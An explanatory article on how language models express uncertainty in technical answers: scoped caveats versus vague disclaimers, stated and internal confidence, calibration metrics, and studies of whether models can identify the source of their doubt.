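# How language models calibrate caveats and uncertainty statements in technical answers

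## What caveats, hedges and calibration are

A caveat is any statement in a language model's answer that limits how far a reader should rely on that answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent prose whether they are right or wrong, so a reader who cannot check an answer depends partly on the signs of doubt in it. Researchers who study calibration examine whether those signs appear in the answers that are actually unreliable.

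Suppose a developer asks whether adding an index to a large table in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, will stop other programs from writing to the table while the index builds. A model could answer, without a caveat, that it won't if the developer uses the command CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY. It could add a general warning that database changes carry risk and that the developer should consult an administrator. Or it could add a more specific warning that the command may fail in this developer's setup, because it cannot run inside a transaction (a group of changes that succeed or fail together) and many tools for changing databases open one automatically. The tool's settings will show whether this one does.

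The advice to consult an administrator is a vague disclaimer because it would fit almost any answer about any database. The remark about transactions is a scoped limitation because it specifies which claim is in doubt and why. In this case, it also specifies what would resolve the doubt.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" in "writes should probably continue". In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) contrast hedges with strengtheners such as "I am sure that". They also report that people use such words loosely. Across the studies they cite, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

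A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or asking for missing information ("Which tool do you use to change the database?"). *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats hedging, abstaining and giving a numeric score as three ways to express the same doubt. It tests models on short stories, each with a yes/no question that the evidence in the story either settles or leaves open. When the evidence doesn't settle the question, a model should write "might", "I don't know" or a low number on a scale from 1 to 5.

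Chatbots have often answered without caveats, hedges or calibrated confidence. In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review asked several of them to identify news articles from excerpts. According to Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined. This result covers only one task and a product from early 2025, but it fairly illustrates the problem that prompted much of this research.

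Not all studies define these terms the same way. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counted a medical disclaimer only if the answer explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a physician did not count. Such advice would fit almost any medical answer, so this rule misses many of the generic warnings that readers see.

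### Two places to look for a model's confidence

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs. The procedure doesn't assign a degree of confidence to the finished answer, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it separately.

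Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty given in the text of a model's output, such as "90% sure" or "low confidence". The model generates it token by token, like the rest of the answer, so it is not guaranteed to reflect how likely the answer is to be correct.

Confidence can also be estimated from the model's behaviour. This internal confidence is how sure the model is, judged by its token probabilities or by how often its repeated answers agree. Token probabilities work well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. They work badly for open questions, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability is split among these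 wordings. They instead ask the question many times, group the answers by meaning and take the share of the largest group. If 14 of 20 answers to the PostgreSQL question amount to "writes continue", the model's internal confidence in that claim is about 70%. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use a similar method in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drawing 20 further answers and counting how many contradict the one the model gave.

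A model's internal confidence can only be estimated, and different methods give different estimates. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to the same reasoning traces (the written-out working that some models produce before they answer). For the model QwQ-32B on HLE, a set of hard expert questions, average confidence across the steps was 0.82 when estimated from the model's hidden internal states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from repeated sampling. The model got 11% of those questions right. Some of the spread is probably due to scaling, because the token-based score has no natural upper limit. The researchers divide it by 8 and cap it at 1, and a different divisor would have given a different average. Still, a claim that a model "was 70% confident inside" means little unless the reader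 knows which method produced the figure.

A model's stated confidence and internal confidence overlap but are not the same. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured both in four models, then let the models abstain from answering. Each measure helped predict which questions a model would skip, even after the analysis controlled for the other.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

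A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer at 80% confidence does not show that a model is badly calibrated, because about one in five such answers should be wrong.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A well-calibrated model can still discriminate poorly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Conversely, a model that gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is far too confident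 in its wrong answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two similar toy cases to argue that researchers need to measure both calibration and discrimination. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of models answering in African languages, also treats them as properties that can fail separately.

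Yona and colleagues (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, because right and wrong answers often carry similar confidence. This loss is the main argument for hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them. The reader still gets a hedged answer and can decide what to do with it.

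Faithfulness is agreement between the certainty a model's words convey and its internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. Yona and colleagues (2024) assess it claim by claim. A response about Barack Obama might state flatly that he is an American politician and then add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". That response is faithful if the model, when asked repeatedly, gives the same profession but different birth years. Hedging a claim on which the answers all agree is as much a fault as flatly stating one on which they differ.

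A model can be faithful and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model learned mostly from outdated manuals. When asked for a command, it gives the same obsolete one on all 20 tries, without a hedge. It is faithful because its words exactly match its internal confidence. But if only six in ten of its unanimous, unhedged answers are right, it is far too confident. In the 2026 paper, the authors call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will remove them.

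The reverse case is a model that is right 60% of the time overall and writes "I'm about 60% sure" under every answer. This model is calibrated, because the figure matches its average accuracy, but unfaithful, because it uses the same words whether its repeated answers to a question agree or contradict one another. Similarly, a boilerplate warning may fairly describe the model's general error rate without helping the reader judge a particular answer.

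Researchers disagree about which of these properties matters most. Yona, Geva and Matias favour faithfulness because they think it is achievable. Faithfulness only requires a model to express in words a signal it already has, not to have the right answer. One objection is that readers care whether the answer is right, and faithful wording passes on any errors in the internal signal. The value of faithfulness therefore depends on how well a model's internal confidence predicts whether its answers are correct.

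### Doubt that more information would remove

The PostgreSQL question involves two kinds of uncertainty. The developer can find out whether their tool opens a transaction by checking its settings. But how many minutes the index will take to build next Tuesday depends partly on traffic that nobody can predict in detail, so the estimate will have some uncertainty however good the model is.

Researchers call reducible doubt epistemic and irreducible doubt aleatoric. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to the Greek for knowledge and to *alea*, Latin for the rolling of dice. More training data or a search through the documentation can reduce epistemic doubt, which comes from the model's ignorance, but no amount of reading can reduce aleatoric doubt, such as doubt about the roll of a fair die.

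In conversation, though, a lot of doubt comes from what the user left out. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The date depends on the country. Even a model trained on every release date could not determine which one to give, so the doubt can't be removed by more training, only by asking the user. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, contain ambiguities of this kind.

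Doubt caused by a missing detail is not clearly reducible or irreducible. It is irreducible if the model has only the question to go on, but becomes reducible if the model may ask for the detail. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the division is partly the analyst's choice, and that it loses much of its meaning once a model can hold a conversation. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) keeps the division but ties it to a stated level of information. When the model has only the original question, the method treats doubt from missing details as one part of the irreducible total and estimates it separately. In the paper's experiments, that component was the best of three at detecting underspecified questions.

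For a reader, the label given to an uncertainty matters less than what could be done about it. Kirchhof and colleagues want models to report which possibilities compete, why the model is uncertain between them and what further information would help, which is close to describing a scoped limitation. They make an exception for answers that go to another program. Software can compare a number with a threshold far more easily than it can interpret a written explanation.

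### Early work on stated confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3, a model now long superseded, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They recorded GPT-3's answers to about 10,000 problems, mostly addition and subtraction, and labelled each answer with the model's success rate on that type of problem. After training GPT-3 on these examples, they tested it on other types of problem. On questions with several correct answers ("name any prime number below 208"), the stated confidences did better than both the model's token probabilities and a fixed guess. On multiplication and division, they did no better than the fixed guess. The researchers noted that their labels could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence merely because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. They also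 warned that a model could become calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without reporting anything about itself. They thought this unlikely for GPT-3, because its strengths in arithmetic differ so much from a human's, but called their evidence on what it had learned tentative.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured confidence from token probabilities in models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model propose an answer, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability on "True" as the model's estimate of its own correctness. For the largest model, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The estimates were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50% unless the prompt included worked examples. Showing the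 model several of its other attempts helped with short answers, but less with code and multi-step mathematics. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This worked on trivia, which the models had been trained on, but the predictions were often badly calibrated on new kinds of task.

Later research gives more reason to stress the "mostly" in that title. In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues found that models that have only had their initial training on text are well calibrated on many question sets, when confidence is measured from repeated answers to the same question. Reasoning step by step before answering broke that calibration, as did the later training that turns these models into assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were about as confident in their wrong answers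 as in their right ones.

### Terms from grading and training

Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score high and less likely to give answers that score low. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025). It can also come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each question has its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, with labels that run from "Essential" to "Pitfall". *Autorubric* (2026) uses a judge's rubric scores directly as the reward in training. When a model is trained this way, a judge that marks answers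 down for hedging can cause the model to stop hedging.

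## What separates a scoped limitation from a vague disclaimer

The warning about transactions in the PostgreSQL answer has five parts: the claim in doubt (the command will work in this setup), the reason for doubt (the tool may open a transaction), the degree of doubt ("may", which is imprecise but better than nothing), the consequence for the reader (no usable index), and a way to settle the question (checking the tool's settings). The advice to consult an administrator gives the reader only a step to take.

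The right next step depends on the source of the doubt. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) pairs ambiguous input with a clarifying question, missing knowledge with a document search, and randomness in text generation with different sampling settings. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) treats questions with several right answers as a separate case. A model asked for an animal that lives in the desert may write "camel" on one run and "scorpion" on the next, and neither answer needs a caveat.

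### Two answers rewritten part by part

Suppose someone taking a cold remedy asks whether they can also take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets for a headache. A vague answer would be: "Yes, that's a normal adult dose. This is general information, so please consult a healthcare professional."

A scoped version would be: "Two 500 mg tablets is a normal adult dose, but many cold remedies already contain paracetamol, and you haven't said which one you're using. Taking both could put you over the daily limit, which can damage your liver. Before taking the tablets, check the remedy's ingredients for paracetamol, also called acetaminophen. If it's there, don't take the tablets as well without asking a pharmacist."

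In the code-review example, a developer pastes in a function that fetches a customer's orders and asks whether it is safe from SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a program's input and the program runs them. The function passes the customer number as a parameter, which the database treats only as data, but it puts the name of the sort column directly into the text of the query. A vague answer would be: "The query uses parameters, so it's protected. No review can catch every vulnerability, so test thoroughly before you deploy."

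A scoped version would be: "The customer number is safe because you pass it as a parameter. I can't tell whether the sort column is safe, because its name goes straight into the query text and the code you pasted doesn't show where the name comes from. If it comes from the web request, an attacker could probably use it to read other customers' data. If your own code picks it from a fixed list, there's no problem. You could check the code that calls this function, or add a list of allowed column names here."

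| Part | Headache answer | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | The tablets are safe to take now | Nobody can inject commands through this query |
| Source of doubt | The user hasn't named the cold remedy | The pasted code doesn't show where the column name comes from |
| Degree of doubt | "Many" remedies contain paracetamol | "Probably" open to attack if the name comes from the web request |
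| Consequence | Possible liver damage | An attacker reads other customers' data |
| Step that would settle it | Read the ingredients on the packet | Read the calling code |

Both rewrites also change the main answer from an unconditional yes to one that depends on something the reader can check. They are more than four times as long as the vague versions, so a model that did this for every claim would produce unreadable answers.

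There is some evidence that the extra information is worth the space and that stating a degree of doubt is not enough. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the explanation that comes with an answer helps a rater judge if the answer is right. Its score averages raters' accuracy over four groups of answers, split by whether the answer was right and whether a rater could judge it correctly without the explanation, so a rater who accepts everything cannot score well just because the model is usually right. Adding outside information to the explanations improved the score, but rewording them to express calibrated confidence did not. For mathematics, the outside information came from cross-checking the answer against the model's other attempts, and for factual questions it came from an external fact-check.

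The raters in these tests were language models. In a check with 19 students on 40 mathematics problems, the models' judgements agreed only moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The fact-check also supplied information that the model did not have. So the study supports putting checkable information in an answer, but doesn't show that a model can find that information by itself.

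### The paste test

A quick way to recognise a vague disclaimer is to ask whether it could be pasted into any other answer. "Please consult a healthcare professional" could go under almost any medical answer, while "You haven't said which cold remedy you're using" only makes sense when the user has left out that detail and the answer depends on it.

Some caveats fall between a scoped limitation and a vague disclaimer. "Paracetamol can damage the liver in overdose" is more informative than advice to see a professional, but it fits any answer about paracetamol and doesn't connect the danger to this user's cold remedy. Testing whether a caveat would fit another answer is therefore most useful when that answer is on the same topic.

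*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) draws a similar line for legal answers. A statement about a deadline, for example, is consequential if it gives a date, a trigger or the form to file, and usually isn't if it only says that deadlines can vary and that the reader should check local rules. But a statement that an issue is disputed, together with what the reader must verify, is also usually not consequential under this scheme, even though it is close to a scoped limitation. The scheme separates legal advice from everything else, so it cannot replace the paste test.

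The paste test can be applied to a single answer without knowing whether that answer is right. But because the test doesn't check correctness, a model can pass it by inventing a specific-sounding reason for doubt.

### The error-rate test

A caveat should also appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Checking this requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

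Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If it puts a caveat on every answer, an answer with a caveat still has a 20% chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that it puts a caveat on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on every answer | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Selective caveat present | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |
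| Selective caveat absent | 80 | 720 | 800 | 10% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the overall error rate with the two rates at which the caveat appears:

P(wrong | caveat) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

A reader with time to check 200 answers would find 120 errors by checking the ones with a caveat, but only about 40 by choosing at random. Answers without a caveat have a 10% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all answers. But 80 wrong answers have no caveat, so a reader who trusts every answer without one will accept them all.

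A caveat's usefulness as a warning depends on the ratio between its rate on wrong answers and its rate on right ones. If it appears on 30% of both, the chance of error stays at 20%, however specific its wording. The chance of error also depends on the model's overall error rate. If the same model got only 5% of easier questions wrong, and still put caveats on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the chance of error would be 24% with a caveat and about 2% without, so the same caveat would be much less cause for alarm.

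### Hard cases

Some caveats pass one or both tests and are still bad, and some fail both but are worth keeping.

Suppose the function in the code review never checks whether the logged-in user is allowed to see this customer's orders. This fault is more serious than the one in the sort column, but according to the review, the function is safe apart from that column. The caveat about the column is specific, so it passes the paste test. Because the review is wrong, a count of whole answers would also credit the model with a caveat on a wrong answer. But the caveat is attached to the wrong claim, and it may draw the developer's attention away from the missing check. Running the error-rate test claim by claim would fix this problem, but it takes far more marking.

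False precision means stating a degree of doubt more exactly than the evidence supports. Suppose a model gives the same answer on 14 of 20 tries and reports that it is "70% sure". With only 20 tries, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 48% to 85% (a standard 95% interval). That range covers only how often the model repeats itself, not how often it is right. Reporting "73.4% sure" would be worse, because no count out of 20 could produce that figure. A more honest report would be "I get this answer about two times in three".

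A limitation can also be true and specific but irrelevant. The headache answer could mention that paracetamol's exact mechanism is still uncertain, but this would not change whether the person should take the tablets. To check whether a caveat matters, the model can imagine the doubt resolved one way and then the other. If the reader would do the same thing in both cases, the model can leave the caveat out.

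General warnings fail both tests by design, but they can still be worth showing. A company's policy may require a notice that its chatbot does not provide medical care. A novice may not know that chatbots can invent references, and a general warning will tell them, though it won't help them pick out the bad answers. In the invented example, the warning on every answer leaves the model's error rate at 20%, but it corrects a reader who had assumed the rate was near zero. Readers learn this mostly the first time they see the warning, so it is better placed once in the interface than under every answer. The warning also shouldn't count as evidence that the model detected a particular problem.

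### Can models identify the source of their doubt?

A model can write a good scoped limitation only if it can work out why its answer is doubtful. In the simplest case, the question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous, but when simply asked to answer the questions, they almost always did. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

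Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence that models recognise it is weaker than it looks, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labels most questions ambiguous will be right about most of the ambiguous ones, even if it can't identify what is unclear about them. The study also sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a response that stated its assumption ("in the US, the date was...") would count only as an answer, even though it handles the ambiguity well.

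In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested three sources of doubt with 650 cases from five datasets. In 250 cases, they withheld documents needed for the answer. Another 250 had an ambiguous question, often made by having GPT-4o remove details from a clear one. In the remaining 150, a model had failed even though the documents contained the answer, so the researchers attributed the failure to lack of ability. For each case, the tested model had to choose whether to search for documents, ask the user or reason step by step.

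The six models chose correctly in 41% to 55% of cases. Always asking the user would have scored 38%, so the weakest models did barely better than that. They mostly erred by asking the user when the problem lay elsewhere. Llama-3-70B identified 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its ability. One example pairs a request for the best yoga class in New York with a document about classes in London. A model might ask whether the user meant London, but that caveat would lead the user to revise a clear request when the problem is the document.

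GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to 61% when it was made to write a follow-up question first, then use that question and its possible answers to judge the source of doubt. The idea is that the model should search if the question has one factual answer, and ask the user if it has several reasonable answers ("which city?").

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 18 models and over 3,500 questions. A model could answer, label the question as lacking information ("data uncertain"), or label it as beyond its own ability ("model uncertain"). The researchers scored each label with F1, which combines the share of relevant cases the model caught with the share of its labels that were right. A perfect score is 100.

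On questions that need outside knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for recognising defective questions and 29 for recognising its own limits. Qwen3-235B showed the most extreme result. On mathematics, its standard version scored 85 for recognising its own limits, while its reasoning version scored 0 despite being slightly more accurate. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may lead a model to treat every question as solvable, and so to attribute its failures to faults in the question. For example, when asked which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008, models that couldn't answer often called this obscure but clear question vague.

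The low scores, however, have two possible causes. A model loses points on the label for its own limits both when it blames the question and when it confidently gives a wrong answer, and a single F1 score doesn't separate these errors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 80 on both labels in mathematics, but a model could do fairly well there by judging how hard a problem looks. The answerable problems came from olympiad-level competitions, while the defective ones were mostly easier problems with a condition removed.

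Ren and colleagues also trained two small models on altered mathematics problems. A model scored 1 for a correct answer or a correct label, 0 for admitting its own limits on a problem it could have solved, and −1 otherwise. Qwen3-4B's score for recognising its own limits rose from 23 to 54 on mathematics and from 8 to 21 on knowledge questions, with no loss of accuracy. Models can therefore be trained, at least partly, to recognise their limits, though the skill carried over only weakly to questions unlike those in training.

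### Finding the source in repeated answers

In the experiments above, a model diagnoses itself. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, instead looked for the source of uncertainty in how a model's answers disagree. They collected ten answers to each question and gave the most inconsistent sets to a second model to diagnose. When asked for the sequence of energy changes in a battery-powered flashlight, the first model began with electrical energy in five answers and chemical energy in the other five. The second model concluded that the first five had missed the fact that a battery stores chemical energy. That diagnosis is specific enough to put in a caveat, and a reader can look up what kind of energy a battery stores.

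Nobody had labelled the true source of doubt in these cases, so the researchers tested the diagnoses indirectly. They clarified each question and measured how much the disagreement shrank. For Llama-3-8B on a set of ambiguous questions, it fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 24% where it was missing knowledge, a modest difference in the expected direction. To test the missing-knowledge diagnosis, they retrieved a short passage on the concept the second model had identified and put it before the question. On difficult physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, but Llama-3-8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. The researchers compared a relevant passage only with no passage, so some of the gain may come from having any helpful text. Many of the remaining errors were slips in logic or calculation, which a missing fact doesn't explain.

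*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can describe the range of answers it would give, such as "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille", without sampling them first. Across 16 models, prompting for such a summary was no better overall than taking the single most likely answer, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5-72B's summary included several options even though its sampled answers all agreed, so it expressed doubts that its own behaviour didn't support. Drawing 10 or 20 answers first and then having the same model summarise them worked better for nearly every model, but took two to three times the generation time.

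The reasons a model gives for its doubt can be just as unreliable. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) gave models a claim and two pieces of evidence and prompted them to explain which conflicts or agreements affected their certainty. They then inserted random words into the input and measured how much each changed the model's internal uncertainty. A faithful explanation should mention words with a large effect more often than words with little. With plain prompting, the correlation between a word's effect and its mention in the explanation was slightly negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13. These explanations would pass the paste test because they discuss the specific claim and evidence, but they don't identify what made the model uncertain.

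The CLUE method finds the passages that the model's attention links most strongly, labels them as agreeing or conflicting, and has the model write its explanation around them. With CLUE, the correlations became positive but stayed small, at 0.10 or below. Twelve people also ranked explanations from two versions of CLUE and from plain prompting. They ranked one of the two CLUE explanations first for overall quality 68% of the time, but random ranking would give 67%, because two of the three explanations in each ranking came from CLUE. The result for helpfulness was a little better, at 73%.

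### Conformal linguistic calibration

A model that can't explain its doubt can still make a weaker claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, NeurIPS 2025) uses the example question "What is the largest US city?" A model that leans towards Los Angeles could hedge with "Possibly Los Angeles". The paper's method would instead produce "a coastal city", which is true of New York, the largest by population.

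The method has four steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to the question and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add other answers, closest in meaning first, to form a series of larger and larger sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring dates are easier to describe together.
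3. Have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it. Larger sets give vaguer claims.
4. Use questions with known answers to choose how much of the sample a set must cover.

The last step is the "conformal" part, after a family of statistical methods that use known cases to set limits on error. The user chooses a tolerable error rate ε and a small probability α that the procedure will fail to meet it. If λ is the required coverage and R(λ) is the resulting error rate, the method looks for a λ that satisfies

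P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

This is a guarantee about the average over many questions like those in step 4. It doesn't mean any particular claim has that chance of being right, and it may not hold for a different kind of question.

Jiang and colleagues asked a model where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Its first answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was the broader "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine." The claim became true only when it widened to the whole of Ukraine. By making its answers less specific in this way, the small model Llama-3-8B did better than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which GPT-4o gets 38% right. This doesn't show that the smaller model knows more, because GPT-4o was giving specific answers while the grading accepted vaguer ones from Llama-3-8B. The researchers also measured how informative the claims were, and this fell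 steadily as accuracy rose.

A hedge and a less specific answer have different drawbacks. "Possibly Los Angeles" gives the reader a candidate to look up, but "possibly" can mean almost any probability, and a program that needs a definite fact can't easily use it. A program can use "a coastal city", but that answer omits the candidate and gives no sign that the model was in doubt, so the reader may not realise there is anything to check. A less specific answer may also be useless, however certain it is, as when a developer asks how long an index will take to build and is told "less than a week". Neither form explains the source of the doubt. A model could combine them ("a coastal city, most likely Los Angeles") and add that "largest" in the question might mean population or area, which would make the answer a scoped limitation.

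*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the same idea to each claim in a longer answer. The model splits its answer into single claims and states its confidence in each. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that clears the threshold. An uncertain birth date might become just a year, while the person's profession stays the same. On two sets of factual writing tasks and five models, this gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than seven alternatives, including deleting the doubtful claims. However, the main version of the method relies on the model's stated confidence, so a wrong date with high stated confidence stays unchanged.

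## Scoring confidence stated as a number

A system that softens or withholds doubtful claims needs a confidence score for each claim. Anyone testing whether a model is less confident in the answers it gets wrong needs these scores too. Researchers get them by asking the model for a number, using its token probabilities, or measuring how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

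### Ways to get the number

The least expensive way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ended each multiple-choice question with a request for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. This method takes a few extra tokens and works on any model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities aren't available.

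A stated confidence can be unreliable because the model generates the number like any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people talk when they are more or less sure, but not how reliable those people are. The numbers also bunch together. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones.

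A model that states its confidence before working on a question can base the number only on how hard the question looks. If it does the work first, it can also consider how the work went. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on command-line tasks, collects estimates beforehand, when the model has seen only the task instruction, and averages five per task.

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation where the provider supplies them. For multiple-choice questions, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* rescales the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1. Because models can favour a letter for its position, the study runs each four-option question four times with the options rotated, which quadruples the number of queries. Some providers don't supply the probabilities, and Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had to do without them for one of the three models in *An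 Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*. For open answers, the probability splits among different wordings of the same claim.

Measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers avoids both problems, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one answer and give confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. Open-ended answers also need to be grouped by meaning. The method fails worst when a model repeats the same mistake on every try, such as an obsolete command, because the wrong answer then gets a high confidence score.

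In another variant, Siddiq and colleagues generate 20 programs per task and use the share that passes the tests as the confidence, which is different from agreement. They note that this confidence is perfectly calibrated for each task, but that is true by definition, because the share that passes is the accuracy. A developer can't compute it without already having the tests.

No method of measuring a model's confidence is best in every setting. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities on exam questions in African languages, but not on the English versions.

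### The formulas

Suppose a model gives n answers. Let pᵢ be its confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The signed overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy:

Gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that is 20 points too confident on half its questions and 20 points too cautious on the other half has a gap of zero.

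Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids most of this cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. If bin b holds n(b) answers, then

ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

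Zero is perfect. A wrong answer given at 95% adds 0.90 to the sum, and a wrong answer given at 55% adds 0.30. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, which is why some training methods use this score as a reward. The term q(1 − q) remains even then, and it is largest for questions the model has an even chance of getting right.

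AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means that it doesn't separate them at all. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

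Selective risk and coverage describe what happens if the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t:

Coverage(t) = (answers with p ≥ t) / n

Risk(t) = (wrong answers with p ≥ t) / (answers with p ≥ t)

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* used these two quantities to measure the share of questions in African languages that a model could answer without exceeding its English error rate. On a translated set of exam questions, that share was 7.6%. Recalibration, which adjusted the confidence values without changing their order, lowered the ECE but didn't raise the share. A developer deciding which answers to send to a person needs a better ranking of answers by confidence, which better calibration alone won't provide.

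### Two models with no calibration error

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A gives a confidence of 70% on every question and is right 70% of the time. Model B gives a confidence of 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 475 + 225 = 700 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0 |
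| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Error rate if it answers only half | 30% (half chosen at random) | 5% |

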